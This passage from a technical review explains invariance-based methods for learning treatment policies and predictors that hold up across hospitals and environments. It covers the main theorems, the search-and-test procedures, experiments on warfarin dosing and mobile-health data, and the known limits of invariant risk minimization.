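- any set that is effect-invariant in training is also effect-invariant at the new hospital and in all other environments with the same contexts.

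It also has the highest worst-case gain among all policies if at least one environment with the test contexts is adversarial. An environment is adversarial if, for some effect-invariant set, the best action based on the full context has no larger effect in any context than the best action based on that set alone.

In an adversarial environment, no policy can gain more than the average of the largest effect available to someone who sees the full context. A policy using the effect-invariant set achieves this average, and the clinic's chosen policy gains at least as much. The chosen policy has the same gain in every environment with the test contexts, because the effects and patients are the same. Therefore, no other policy can have a higher worst-case gain.

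The two-environment example from the 2023 paper, in which treatment adds 1 + X to the reward, satisfies the adversarial condition. X is the only context variable and {X} is effect-invariant, so the full context contains nothing outside the invariant set. X has the same distribution in both environments. The policy that treats patients when X exceeds −1 therefore achieves the largest possible gain in both. The clinic can calculate this gain in advance from the training effects and the new contexts, but not the average reward.

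The adversarial condition can fail when the unstable variables remain useful in every environment. Saengkyongam and colleagues describe a model in which two observed variables depend on a hidden variable that changes the treatment effect. If the coefficients linking them to the hidden variable always lie between 0.9 and 1, the observed variables are not effect-invariant, but a policy should still use them. The condition would hold if the model also included an environment that had the test contexts and both coefficients equal to 0.

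### The earlier result for prediction

Christiansen and colleagues had already used confounding-removing interventions in 2020 to study prediction. In their model, an outcome is Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ combines noise with the influence of a hidden confounder. The confounder may also affect X. For any predictor g, the expected squared error is

E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + Var(ξ) + 2E[ξ(f(X) − g(X))].

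The last term can make a non-causal predictor better than f. If X carries information about ξ, a predictor can use X to predict part of the noise. A confounding-removing intervention makes X independent of the confounder, so this term becomes 0 and every predictor has an error of at least Var(ξ). The causal function f has an error of exactly Var(ξ) under every intervention on X. So if the set contains at least one confounding-removing intervention, no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than f.

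One such intervention is enough here, whatever distribution it gives X, because the error of f never changes. An invariant policy's reward changes when a hospital treats different patients, so the theorem about policies needs a counterpart for each environment.

If the set of interventions includes none that removes confounding, another predictor g may have a smaller worst-case error than f. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the mean squared difference between f and such a g is at most 4Var(ξ) under any intervention in the set. They also show that a predictor optimal for one set of interventions can do worse than f if the real interventions fall outside that set.

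Even when f is known to be optimal, the training distribution still has to determine what f is. It can do so with an instrument, for instance, which is a variable that influences Y only through X and is independent of the confounder. Even then, it determines f only at values of X that occur in training. If f could be any continuous function, two models can agree on the training data and differ by any amount elsewhere. Christiansen and colleagues prove that in this case, if interventions move X into a region that training never covered, no predictor has a bounded excess error over all the models that fit the training data.

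An assumption about the shape of f can restore a guarantee. If f is linear, for example, its values in training can determine it everywhere. A weaker assumption is that the slope of f never exceeds K. Two such functions that agree at a training point can differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ from it. When all the interventions are confounding-removing, the excess worst-case error is therefore at most 4K²δ², where δ is the greatest distance from the training values. When only some of them are, the bound is

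4K²δ² + 4Kδ√Var(ξ).

With K = 1 and Var(ξ) = 1, this second bound is 0.44 at δ = 0.1 but 8 at δ = 1. The unavoidable error is 1 in both cases, so the guarantee soon loses its practical value as patients become less like those in training.

The theorems about policies avoid this problem by requiring every context to be possible in every environment. That condition is hard to meet in medicine. If the training hospitals treated only adults, none of the theorems covers a children's hospital, even if the biology is the same.

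### When people respond to the predictor

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, May 2026) extends the prediction results to cases where people change their own data after seeing how a predictor works. In the paper's example, an insurer uses a car's colour and number of safety features to predict whether the driver will make a claim. A driver who wants a lower premium can add safety features, which reduces the real risk, or choose a different colour, which does not. The paper models this as a game in which a leader publishes a predictor and a follower then chooses an intervention to serve their own aims. The set E contains every environment the follower could bring about.

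The leader wants to avoid variables that the follower can manipulate without changing the outcome Y. Kühne and colleagues call a variable forbidden if it is a direct effect of Y that the follower can change, or if it is downstream of such an effect. They study an invariant set called the stable blanket, which contains the direct causes of Y, the direct effects of Y that are not forbidden, and the other direct causes of those effects. Among all predictors that do not use forbidden variables, including those based only on the direct causes of Y, the one based on the stable blanket has the smallest expected error in every environment.

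They tested the approach on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with coloured light sources and several sensors. The leader had to predict a yes-or-no outcome derived from one sensor, and the follower could choose among up to 49 settings to lower the average prediction. When the follower had many settings to choose from, the predictor that used all the variables had the largest error. A predictor that used the light settings and one stable pair of sensors had the smallest error for all but the most restricted followers. A causal graph based on the partial information available about the device would have excluded that pair, but statistical tests contradicted the graph, possibly because background light affected all the sensors. The guarantee for the stable blanket therefore depends on the accuracy of the graph used to find it.

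Kühne and colleagues prove that, under a condition close to the one for policies, the stable-blanket predictor has the smallest worst-case error among all measurable predictors, including those that use forbidden variables. Measurable predictors include practically any function someone could use. The condition is that each environment has a counterpart in which the stable-blanket variables have the same distribution and the forbidden variables add no information about Y to what the other variables provide. The result also holds if the follower can only approach such a counterpart, as long as the advantage of using the forbidden variables shrinks to 0.

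They also give a version that is easier to check on a graph. For each environment, the follower must be able to replace the changeable direct effects of Y with independent noise without changing anything else. Any direct effect of Y downstream of a changeable one must also be changeable.

Their counterexample shows why the downstream condition matters. Let Y be a fair coin toss. The follower can set X₂, a direct effect of Y, in any way. Another variable, X₁, equals Y when X₂ = 0, and when X₂ = 1 it equals Y with probability 1 − p, where p is less than one half. Both variables are forbidden and the stable blanket is empty, so its predictor always gives a probability of 1/2 and has an expected squared error of 0.25. With p = 0.1, a predictor that uses X₁ and X₂ has an error of at most 0.09 in every environment, because X₁ equals Y with probability at least 0.9 however the follower sets X₂.

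The same difficulty can arise for policies. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest that confounding-removing counterparts exist if E contains arbitrary interventions on the variables that environments change directly. This is true in the worked example, but it can fail if the clinic also measures

X₄ = X₁ + U + N₄,

where N₄ is another independent standard normal variable and the equation is the same everywhere. X₄ is downstream of X₁, so no invariant set contains either of them, and the best invariant policy still earns 0.80. No intervention on X₁ can remove U from X₄, so no confounding-removing environment exists and the optimality theorem does not apply. But X₄ − X₁ equals U + N₄, a reading of U that is equally reliable in every environment. A policy that takes action 0 when X₂ + (X₄ − X₁)/2 is positive earns 0.98 everywhere, so excluding the two unstable variables lowers the worst-case value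 by 0.18.

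## How are invariant policies found in data, and how far can the search be trusted?

The theorems assume that the invariant sets of context variables are already known. A clinic usually has only its records, so it must search them for invariant sets, and the worst-case guarantee holds only if the set it chooses is truly invariant. Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021) give a search method for contextual bandits along with the theorems.

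### The search, step by step

The method starts with records from several training environments. Each record gives the patient's context, the action, the reward and the environment. It also gives the probability with which the logging policy, the policy in use when the clinic collected the data, chose that action. The method then goes through every subset S of the context variables, from the empty set to the full context:

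1. Choose a test policy that uses only the variables in S.
2. In each environment, draw a resample of the records in which the actions look as if the test policy had chosen them.
3. Pool the resamples and fit a model that predicts the reward from the variables in S.
4. Subtract each prediction from the actual reward to get a residual, and test whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment.
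5. If the test finds no significant difference, accept S, fit the best policy that uses only S, and estimate its expected reward.

The method returns the policy with the highest estimated reward among the accepted sets, or nothing if it accepted no set.

To fit the policy in step 5, Saengkyongam and colleagues predict each action's reward from S and take the action with the highest prediction. They weight each record by one over the probability that the logging policy gave its action, so a record whose action had probability 0.1 counts five times as much as one whose action had probability 0.5. This corrects for the logging policy choosing some actions more often than others, provided that it gave every action at least some minimum probability in every context.

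### How the logging policy can hide an invariant set

A logging policy that uses X₁ can make the invariant set {X₂} look unstable, as in the earlier example. If the clinic takes action 0 with probability 0.8 when X₂ + X₁/2 is positive and 0.2 otherwise, patients with X₂ = 0 have an average reward of 0.34 at k = 1 and −0.34 at k = −1.

Resampling removes this difference. Suppose the test policy is a coin toss. Each record's weight is the probability of its action under the test policy divided by the probability of that action under the logging policy. The weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for an action that the clinic favoured and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for one that it avoided. The method draws a resample of distinct records, with probability proportional to the product of their weights. If the dataset is large enough, both actions are about equally common in the resample at every value of X₁, and patients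 with X₂ = 0 average about 0 in both environments.

Weighting the records directly would not be enough, because the statistic in this kind of test is not a weighted average. If the clinic had always followed the sign of X₂ + X₁/2, some actions would never occur in some contexts, and resampling could not supply them. If it had taken an action with probability 0.01, resampling to mimic a coin toss would give that action a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and a few records could dominate the resample.

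### Why one test policy per subset is enough

Infinitely many policies use only the variables in S, but Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that testing one of them is enough. They assume faithfulness, which here means that the reward distribution given S is the same across environments only if S d-separates the environment from the reward, never by numerical coincidence. Since d-separation depends on the graph and not on which of these policies is used, if the distribution is the same across environments under one of them, it is the same across environments under all of them.

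This result is about exact distributions. In practice, the choice of policy can determine whether a test detects that a set is unstable. Suppose the test policy in the worked example always takes action 0, and the data contain equal numbers of patients from k = 1 and k = −1. The set {X₁} is unstable, since patients with X₁ = 2 have an average reward of 1 in the first environment and −1 in the second. But these relationships cancel in the pooled data, so the fitted model predicts 0 for everyone and the residuals equal the rewards. The rewards from action 0 have the same distribution in both environments, so comparing residuals cannot detect the instability with any number of records.

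A test policy that takes action 0 when X₁ is positive and action 1 otherwise does reveal it. The pooled prediction is still 0, but the average residual is now 0.56 at k = 1 and −0.56 at k = −1.

Saengkyongam and colleagues propose two ways to choose the test policy. The first is to search half of the records for the policy that gives the smallest p-value, then run the test on the other half, because using the same records for both would make invariant sets fail too often. The second takes less computation. It tests "always take action a" separately for each action, with a stricter threshold to allow for the several tests. This prevents differences under one action from cancelling those under another, but it would not help with {X₁} here, because the residuals differ only if the action depends on X₁.

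### The cost of trying every subset

A set of d context variables has 2ᵈ subsets, so ten variables give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest first discarding variables that don't help to predict the reward, or using a greedy search. The greedy search starts from the empty set and, at each step, considers the subsets that add or remove one variable. It moves to the accepted subset with the highest estimated reward or, if the test rejects them all, to the one with the largest p-value. This is much faster than testing every subset but can miss the best one.

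Probably no shortcut always works. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Gu and colleagues that finding exact invariance is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The paper's method, which is for prediction, gives each set of variables a probability of being the invariant set rather than accepting or rejecting it. The exact calculation still covers every subset, but an approximation that estimates a probability for each variable was fast enough for gene data with 6,169 variables. The argument that these probabilities settle on the right answer assumes that only one set is invariant. This assumption fails in the worked example, where both {X₂} and the empty set are invariant.

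### Testing whether effects agree

A test for effect-invariant sets has to compare the effects of the action and ignore differences in the general level of reward. Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023) give two such tests for the case where the choice is between treating and not treating.

The first is a Wald test, which checks whether estimated coefficients are further from zero than chance would explain. It uses a model with three parts:

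reward = main effect + treatment × (effect shared by all environments) + treatment × (extra effect in environment e).

The effects are linear functions of the variables in S. If S is effect-invariant, all the coefficients of the extra effects are zero. The main effect may differ between environments, and the model for it may be wrong. To allow for this, the test reweights the records as if a policy using only S had chosen the treatments, then subtracts from each treatment indicator (1 or 0) its probability under that policy. The reweighted difference averages zero in every context, so errors in the main effect do not distort the estimated treatment effects in large samples.

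The second test allows nonlinear effects. It fits a model of the reward on part of the data, and uses it to calculate a substitute for each remaining patient's treatment effect, called a pseudo-outcome:

- For a treated patient, it is the predicted effect plus (actual reward − predicted reward)/(probability of treatment).
- For an untreated patient, it is the predicted effect minus (actual reward − predicted reward)/(probability of no treatment).

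For example, suppose the reward model predicts 5 with treatment and 3 without, when the true averages are 7 and 4. The predicted effect is 2 and the true effect is 3. If the clinic treated half of these patients at random, the average pseudo-outcome is 2 + 2/0.5 = 6 for treated patients and 2 − 1/0.5 = 0 for untreated patients. The overall average is 3, the true effect, even though the reward model was wrong. It would also be correct if the reward model were right and the treatment probabilities wrong, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust. The test then checks whether patients with the same values of S have different average pseudo-outcomes in different environments.

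Saengkyongam and colleagues compared the tests on simulated data with two training environments, three context variables and between 1,000 and 8,000 observations. Only {X₂} was effect-invariant. The doubly robust test wrongly rejected it about 5% of the time in every setting, as intended. The Wald test did the same when the treatment effects were linear, and it rejected the other sets more often. It did not keep to the 5% rate when the effects were nonlinear.

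### Level against power

An invariance test can reject an invariant set or fail to reject an unstable one. Its level is the highest probability of the first error, which researchers often set at 5%. Its power is the probability that it rejects a particular unstable set. The proofs for the off-policy test and the Wald test establish only that the level is controlled in the limit of unlimited data. They do not guarantee any particular power for a given number of records.

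For the worst case, the test's power to reject unstable sets matters more than how often it wrongly rejects invariant ones. If it rejects an invariant set, the search may fall back on a smaller invariant set or return nothing. This can lower the reward, but the best policy for any invariant set is still at least as good as a fixed action in every environment. If the test accepts an unstable set, however, none of the theorems applies to the policy built on it.

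The last step of the search makes this error more damaging, because it picks the accepted policy with the highest training reward, and unstable variables often raise that reward. If all the training hospitals in the worked example have k close to 1, the best policy using X₁ and X₂ earns about 0.98 there, against 0.80 for the X₂ policy. If the test accepts both sets, the search will normally choose the policy using X₁ and X₂, which earns −0.21 at k = −3.

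A smaller significance level makes wrongful acceptance more likely, even though it sounds more cautious. Suppose the average residual of an unstable set differs by 0.2 between two environments, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the probability that a simple comparison of averages misses the difference.

| Records from each environment | Unstable set accepted at the 5% level | Unstable set accepted at the 1% level |
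|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 88% |
| 400 | 19% | 40% |

Resampling further reduces the amount of usable data. The proof that the off-policy test has the right level requires the resample to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of records. With the square root as a rough ceiling, 10,000 records from each hospital provide a resample of only 100. In practice, Saengkyongam and colleagues choose the resample size with a goodness-of-fit check.

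Testing more subsets makes it more likely that one containing an unstable variable will pass. If one of ten variables is unstable, 512 of the 1,024 subsets contain it. Even if the test has a 99% chance of rejecting each of these, about five will pass on average, and one of them may well have the highest training reward.

Even a test with perfect power could only establish that a set is invariant in the training environments. Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that such a set is also invariant in all other environments, which requires the training environments to be varied enough.

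### Evidence from simulations

Three groups of experiments test these methods on policies. They differ in how much of the data is real.

| Experiment | Contexts | Actions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 simulations | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Warfarin, original data | Real patients | Simulated | Calculated from real patients' suitable doses |
| Warfarin, altered data | Real patients plus one artificial variable | Simulated | Calculated from real patients' suitable doses |
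| Mobile health, invariance tests | Real users | Real, randomized | Real step counts |
| Mobile health, policy comparison | Real users | Simulated | Simulated from a model of each user |

The 2021 simulations used a version of the worked example with three actions, in which environments also changed the mean of X₂. In the first experiment, Saengkyongam and colleagues assumed the invariant set was known. They trained one policy on X₂ and another on both variables, using 10,000 observations from either two or six environments, and measured each policy's regret in unseen environments. The X₂ policy's worst regret was smaller and remained bounded, while the other policy's worst regret did not remain bounded. The difference could be large in environments far from the training ones.

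This fits the theory. In the worked example, the regret of the X₂ policy cannot exceed 0.33, because even someone who could see U would earn only 1.13. But the experiment doesn't show whether the search can find X₂.

In the second experiment, the logging policy used both context variables, and the researchers ran the off-policy test on all four subsets of them 500 times, with total sample sizes of 1,000, 3,000, 9,000, 27,000 and 81,000. The test accepted {X₂} at high rates at every sample size, while its acceptance rates for the other three sets fell only gradually as the sample grew. For the same total number of observations, the test had more power when they came from more environments. The test therefore worked as intended with large samples, but the problem had only two context variables, which made searching the subsets easy.

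### Warfarin dosing

The warfarin dataset includes the dose that suited each patient, so the researchers could calculate a reward for any dose a policy might choose. They kept the ten features that best predicted the suitable dose and used an artificial logging policy based on body mass index to choose the actions. The reward should be higher when the chosen dose is closer to the suitable one, but the formula in the paper lacks the minus sign needed for this.

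The policies were trained on three of the four clusters of research groups and tested on the fourth, rotating through all four. The invariant method did about as well as using all the features or choosing features purely for their training reward. Requiring invariance hardly reduced performance, but it also had no visible benefit, perhaps because the clusters were too similar.

Saengkyongam and colleagues then altered the data to create a problem that invariance should solve. They removed the two genetic features and added an artificial variable that depended on them differently in each cluster. The invariant method now did better than both alternatives in most test clusters. It nearly matched a version that was prevented from using the artificial variable, except when cluster 3 was the test environment. There, the invariance test failed to exclude the variable. The researchers suggest that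 the variable's relationship to the reward may not have differed enough among the other three clusters for the test to detect. The test's significance level does not control this kind of error, which occurred in one of only four test cases.

This study's procedure was also looser than the one in the theory. The researchers kept the 20 sets with the largest p-values, rather than applying a 5% threshold, and then selected the three with the highest estimated rewards. This rule always accepts 20 sets, even if all of them are unstable. The p-values were still useful, because among sets with similar training rewards, those with larger p-values tended to have higher rewards in the test cluster.

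### A mobile-health trial

The 2023 paper used data from HeartSteps V1, a 42-day trial of an app that encourages people to walk. The app decided at random, up to five times a day, whether to send a suggestion. The reward was the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. Saengkyongam and colleagues treated each of 27 users as an environment, with an average of about 160 decisions per user.

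The analysis covered four variables that might change the effect of a suggestion: the time of day, the user's location, how much the user's step count had varied recently, and how often the user opened the app. The test of full invariance rejected every subset of these variables at the 5% level, but the Wald test for effect-invariance accepted five subsets.

| Accepted set | p-value |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 0.61 |
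| Time of day, step variation | 0.58 |
| Step variation | 0.53 |
| Time of day, location | 0.09 |
| Time of day, location, step variation | 0.08 |

Every subset that included app use had a p-value close to zero, which is strong evidence against those sets. The evidence in favour of the accepted sets is weaker, especially for the two that include location. When the researchers left out one user, the set containing only time of day and location no longer passed. The analysis also assumes that a user's decisions are independent given the context.

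The trial was over, so nobody could try a new policy on its users. Instead, Saengkyongam and colleagues left out one user at a time, learned a policy from the other 26, and simulated the missing user's rewards with a regression model fitted to that user's own data. For 17 of the 27 users, the policy based on effect-invariant sets did better than one using all four variables (p = 0.008), though the average improvement was small.

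This is encouraging, but the simulated treatment effects were linear, as the Wald test assumes. Any two of the training groups also shared 25 of their 26 users, so the 27 comparisons were not fully independent. Finally, improving results for most users does not establish that the worst-off user does better.

### When some target data exist

Many of these difficulties arise because the search has no rewards from the new environment. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (June 2026) study what changes when a few outcomes from that environment are available. Their results are for prediction with linear models, not for policies. The learner has many labelled records from a source environment, a few from one target environment, and a list of sets that might be invariant. It trains a predictor on the source records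 for each set, then uses the target records to choose among the predictors.

Whether this helps depends on the margin, the difference in target error between a candidate and the best one. With M candidates and n target records, it is enough for every inferior candidate to have a margin above roughly

log(M)/n,

provided that the source data are plentiful and the contexts in the source and target are not too different. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target records may require margins of about √(log(M)/n). With 1,024 candidates and 100 target records, and ignoring constants, these thresholds are 0.07 and 0.26.

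To reach the smaller threshold, Kostin and colleagues split the target records in two. They train a target-only predictor on the first half and discard every candidate that differs too much from it. If no candidate survives, they use the target-only predictor to protect against harm from misleading source data. Otherwise, they use the second half to combine the surviving candidates into one predictor, discard those too far from it, and repeat until the list stops changing.

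To get within ε of the lowest possible error, a learner using only target data needs a number of records proportional to d/ε, where d is the number of variables. In favourable cases, a learner with a good invariant candidate needs a number proportional to d. For ten variables and ε = 0.01, these numbers are about 1,000 and 10, again ignoring constants.

Kostin and colleagues also prove that, even with only two candidates and unlimited source data, no algorithm can reliably match the better one if the margin is much smaller than 1/n. A small target sample is therefore most useful for ruling out sets that would do serious damage in the target. The guarantee covers only the target that supplied the records, so it does not extend to a third hospital.

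### When invariance holds only approximately

A real mechanism may differ slightly between hospitals, and a test with enough power will reject a set even when its instability is too small to matter. A bound that grows with the size of the deviation would be more useful than a yes-or-no answer. Goddard and Xiang (2026) prove such a bound for classification, a prediction problem, in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*. Their November 2026 result assumes that the new environment supplies contexts but no labels.

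Imagine that the share of patients with a disease varies between hospitals, even among patients of the same age. In the training hospitals, a blood marker averages 10 in sick patients of a given age and 4 in healthy ones. If it averages 7 among patients of that age at a new hospital, the share p who are sick satisfies

7 = 10p + 4(1 − p),

so p = 0.5. The hospital can estimate this without a single diagnosis, as long as the averages of 10 and 4 also hold there.

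The theorem bounds the error rate at the new hospital by the error rate of the best valid choice of variables, plus terms for estimation error, limited data and deviation from invariance. If sick patients at the new hospital actually average 9, the true share is 0.6, so the estimate is off by 0.1. The deviation term is then at least 0.97, and since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is almost uninformative. The term is this large partly because of the marker's scale. If the clinic records the marker as its distance from 7, the term can fall to about 0.11.

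The bound cannot certify safety before deployment, because its deviation term includes the marker averages of sick and healthy patients at the new hospital, which cannot be calculated without diagnoses. Goddard and Xiang leave a fuller theory of approximate invariance to future work. In an experiment with the light tunnel that Kühne and colleagues also used, Goddard and Xiang's method was more accurate than standard classifiers and an earlier invariance method for all three choices of test environment.

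For contextual bandits, the earlier bound on estimation errors also covers small deviations from invariance. If the expected rewards learned in training are within ε of the true ones for every action and every value of S in every environment, then the learned policy's expected reward in each environment is within 2ε of that of the best policy using S. Because this condition includes unseen environments, the training records can rule out values of ε that are too small but cannot confirm that a value is large enough.

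## How many training environments are enough?

The search for invariant sets relies on the assumption that any set that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all other environments. This assumption fails if two training hospitals both have k = 1, because every set of context variables is then invariant across them, including {X₁, X₂}, which is not invariant across all hospitals.

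Two different hospitals can also have the same best policy by coincidence. The coefficient of X₁ in the expected reward of action 0, given both context variables, is k/(k² + 1), which is 0.4 at both k = 2 and k = 1/2. The best policy in both hospitals is therefore to take action 0 when X₂ + 0.4X₁ is positive. This policy earns 1.07 in one hospital and 0.87 in the other, compared with 0.80 for the X₂ policy, but it earns −0.10 at k = −3.

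This coincidence holds only for averages. If U is the only source of noise, the variance of the reward given the context is 0.2 at k = 2 and 0.8 at k = 1/2, so a test that compares whole distributions can still reject {X₁, X₂}. A third hospital with k = 1 would also reveal the problem, because its coefficient is 0.5.

### When training invariances persist

How rare such accidents are depends on how the environments vary. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) study this for prediction, using families of environments indexed by a parameter such as k. They ask when an average outcome that is stable across the training environments is also stable across the whole family.

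It is not enough for the distributions to change continuously with the parameter. Suppose a number θ between 0 and 1 indexes the hospitals, and k equals 1 up to θ = 1/4 and then falls steadily to −3. Observing every hospital with θ below 1/4 gives infinitely many training environments, but they are all identical.

A stronger condition, that every probability is an analytic function of the parameter, excludes this case. An analytic function equals a power series near every point, so it cannot stay constant on an interval and then start to change. Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two distinct environments are then enough, provided that the parameter varies over an unbroken range and that contexts and outcomes have finitely many possible values. The exceptions are coincidences like k = 2 and k = 1/2.

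The theorem assumes that the learner knows the training distributions exactly. The coefficient of X₁ is 0.400 when k = 2 and 0.405 when k = 0.51. A comparison of averages would need more than 200,000 records of action 0 from each hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

### Invariant risk minimization

A search over subsets needs a list of meaningful variables. An image classifier has only pixels, and no subset of pixels corresponds to "the animal without the background". In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization, a method for prediction that learns what to keep. It looks for a representation φ, which turns the input into a summary, and a predictor w that acts on the summary:

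minimize the total training loss of w(φ(X)), subject to w being an optimal predictor from φ(X) in every training environment.

Kamath and colleagues show that, for squared error and the usual loss in yes-or-no classification, a suitable w exists exactly when the average outcome given φ(X) is the same in every environment where that value of φ(X) occurs. This condition is weaker than invariance of the whole distribution, and the accident at k = 2 and k = 1/2 would satisfy it.

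The standard test case uses images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The label records, with some noise, whether the digit is below 5. In the original version, predicting the label from the digit is wrong 25% of the time in every environment, while predicting it from the colour is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on colour, so it is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment. The exact form of invariant risk minimization produces one that relies on the digit and is wrong 25% of the time.

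Because the exact constraint is hard to enforce, the practical one restricts w to linear functions. For a single-number prediction, this requires only that multiplying all the predictions by a constant cannot reduce the loss in any training environment. Kamath and colleagues show how much weaker this is than the exact constraint in a second version of the problem, where the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time. The two training environments are in the first two rows of the table, and the loss is half the squared error.

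| How often the colour disagrees | Ordinary training | Exact version | Linear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The linear version does worse in the test environment than training with no invariance requirement, and adding more training environments of the same kind would not rule out its solution. For a fixed predictor, the linear constraint gives one equation per environment, and both sides of the equation change linearly with how often the colour disagrees. A predictor that satisfies the constraint in two environments therefore satisfies it in all of them, including the test environment.

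In neural network experiments on this second problem, the linear version had about the same test loss as ordinary training, so it gave no protection. The failure was milder than in the exact calculation.

### Fewer environments than unstable features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, had already found a limit set by the number of environments. In their model, a label y is 1 or −1. Invariant features have a normal distribution with mean yμ, where μ is the same in every environment. Another d features, called environmental, have mean yμₑ and variance σₑ², which both depend on the environment e. The learner sees only a mixture of all these features, from which it could in principle recover them.

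Suppose first that the mixture is linear and the learner has unlimited data from n training environments. If n is greater than d, every linear representation that meets the constraint and supports a useful predictor ignores the environmental features, except when the environments are arranged in special ways. If n is at most d and the vectors μₑ are linearly independent, some representation that uses environmental features meets the constraint and has a lower training error than the best predictor that uses only invariant features.

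To see why, suppose both labels are equally likely and the single invariant feature equals y plus standard normal noise. Predicting the label from this feature's sign is wrong 16% of the time. Two environmental features, also with standard normal noise, have means 2y and y in the first training hospital and y and 2y in the second.

The sum of the two environmental features has mean 3y and variance 2 in both hospitals. The best predictor from the sum is the same in both, so the sum meets the constraint exactly. Its sign mispredicts y 1.7% of the time in these hospitals, so it looks much better than the invariant feature. In a new hospital where the means are −2y and −y, its sign is wrong 98.3% of the time. Using the sum and the invariant feature together lowers the training error to about 1%, but the error in the new hospital is still 93%.

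In general, a weighted sum with weights p meets the constraint if p · μₑ = cσₑ² in every training environment, for some constant c. Each environment adds one equation, and there are d weights to choose. With two features and two hospitals, a useful solution exists. Adding a third hospital with means 2y and 2y rules it out, because only weights of zero satisfy all three equations. If the third hospital's means are 1.5y and 1.5y instead, the solution still works, because the sum has mean 3y there too. So only environments that differ in new ways count toward the threshold. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have many more environmental features than there are training environments.

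When the mixture and the representation can be non-linear, no number of environments is enough by itself. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features in a region around each training environment and all the features elsewhere. With 1,000 environmental features of variance 1, they can choose the regions so that fewer than one training example in ten trillion falls outside them. This predictor scores almost the same as the ideal one on the practical training objective. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, nearly every example falls outside the regions, and the predictor behaves like one trained without an invariance requirement.

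Kamath and colleagues point out that this construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorize them. The policy theorems exclude the most extreme form of this by requiring every context to be possible in every environment, but some contexts may still be too rare to learn from.

### When a true invariance is the wrong choice

The failures described so far come from features that only appear to be invariant. Kamath and colleagues also give an example in which two invariances hold in every environment, but the training data favour the wrong one.

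X₁ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probability 1/3 each. X₂ takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/3 − θ each, and otherwise equals 0. Only θ, which lies between −1/6 and 1/3, differs between environments. The outcome Y is 1 or −1, and its average is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone. The joint relationship between Y and the two variables changes with θ in a way that prevents any invariant predictor from using both.

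The candidates are therefore 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂. Since Y² is always 1, half the expected squared error of either predictor is

½(1 − 0.09 · E[X²]),

where X is the variable it uses. The mean of X₁² is always 2/3, so the first predictor has a loss of 0.47 everywhere. The mean of X₂² is 2/3 − 2θ, so the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ.

If every training environment has a negative θ, the X₂ predictor has the lower loss in all of them. At θ = −0.1, its loss is 0.461. But as θ approaches 1/3, X₂ is almost always 0 and the predictor's loss approaches 0.50. The X₁ predictor has the better worst case, but the method would not choose it however many training environments with negative θ were added. The same problem arises for the policy results when there are two invariant sets and no larger invariant set contains both.

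One remedy is to require the joint distribution of the representation and the outcome to be the same in every environment, which would select X₁ here. Kamath and colleagues consider this too strict for general use. If a disease is more common in one hospital than in another, no representation can satisfy this requirement.

### Repairs and confirmations since 2021

Sampling error is a further difficulty because two finite datasets almost never agree exactly. To imitate sampling error in three training environments, Kamath and colleagues changed the disagreement rates in the coloured-digit problem by at most half a percentage point. The linear version with an exact constraint then learned to predict 0 for every image. They cite 2021 work by Ahuja, Wang and others that addresses this by letting the constraint hold only approximately. That work also bounds how much data is needed to come close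 to the result with unlimited data. The approximate constraint fixes the sensitivity to sampling but does not remove false solutions that exist even with unlimited data.

Other work measures how much the environments differ instead of counting them. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, describes a 2026 result by Zheng and Teng that large enough shifts among a few training environments bring the learned model close to the invariant one. This fits the example with the two environmental features, where a well-chosen third hospital helped more than any number of similar ones. But Zheng notes that the analysis makes a strong assumption about overlap between the environments.

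In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) confirmed the basic weakness for a different training objective. Maximal coding rate reduction favours representations that put each class in its own direction. A network trained this way to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds correctly classified only 10.9% of waterbirds photographed against land, a combination that was rare in training.

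Zhou and colleagues then added an invariance requirement: the same coding operation must be optimal in every training environment. They analysed a model with one feature that always equals the label and another that disagrees with the label at a rate that varies between environments. A representation that uses only the unstable feature satisfies the requirement exactly. If that feature is nearly always right in training and nearly always wrong in the test environment, the classifier is too. Every possible test input can also occur in training, so a lack of overlap does not explain this failure.

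### Environments as random draws

We can instead assume that environments are drawn at random from a population, so that the next hospital is drawn in the same way as the training hospitals. Guarantees based on this assumption don't need invariance.

If one fixed predictor does badly in 5% of hospitals, the probability that n random hospitals include none of these is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. A learner that chooses among 1,000 predictors needs more hospitals, because the chance that at least one bad predictor passes by luck grows with the number of predictors. Adding up the probabilities for all 1,000 shows that 194 hospitals are enough to keep this chance below 5%.

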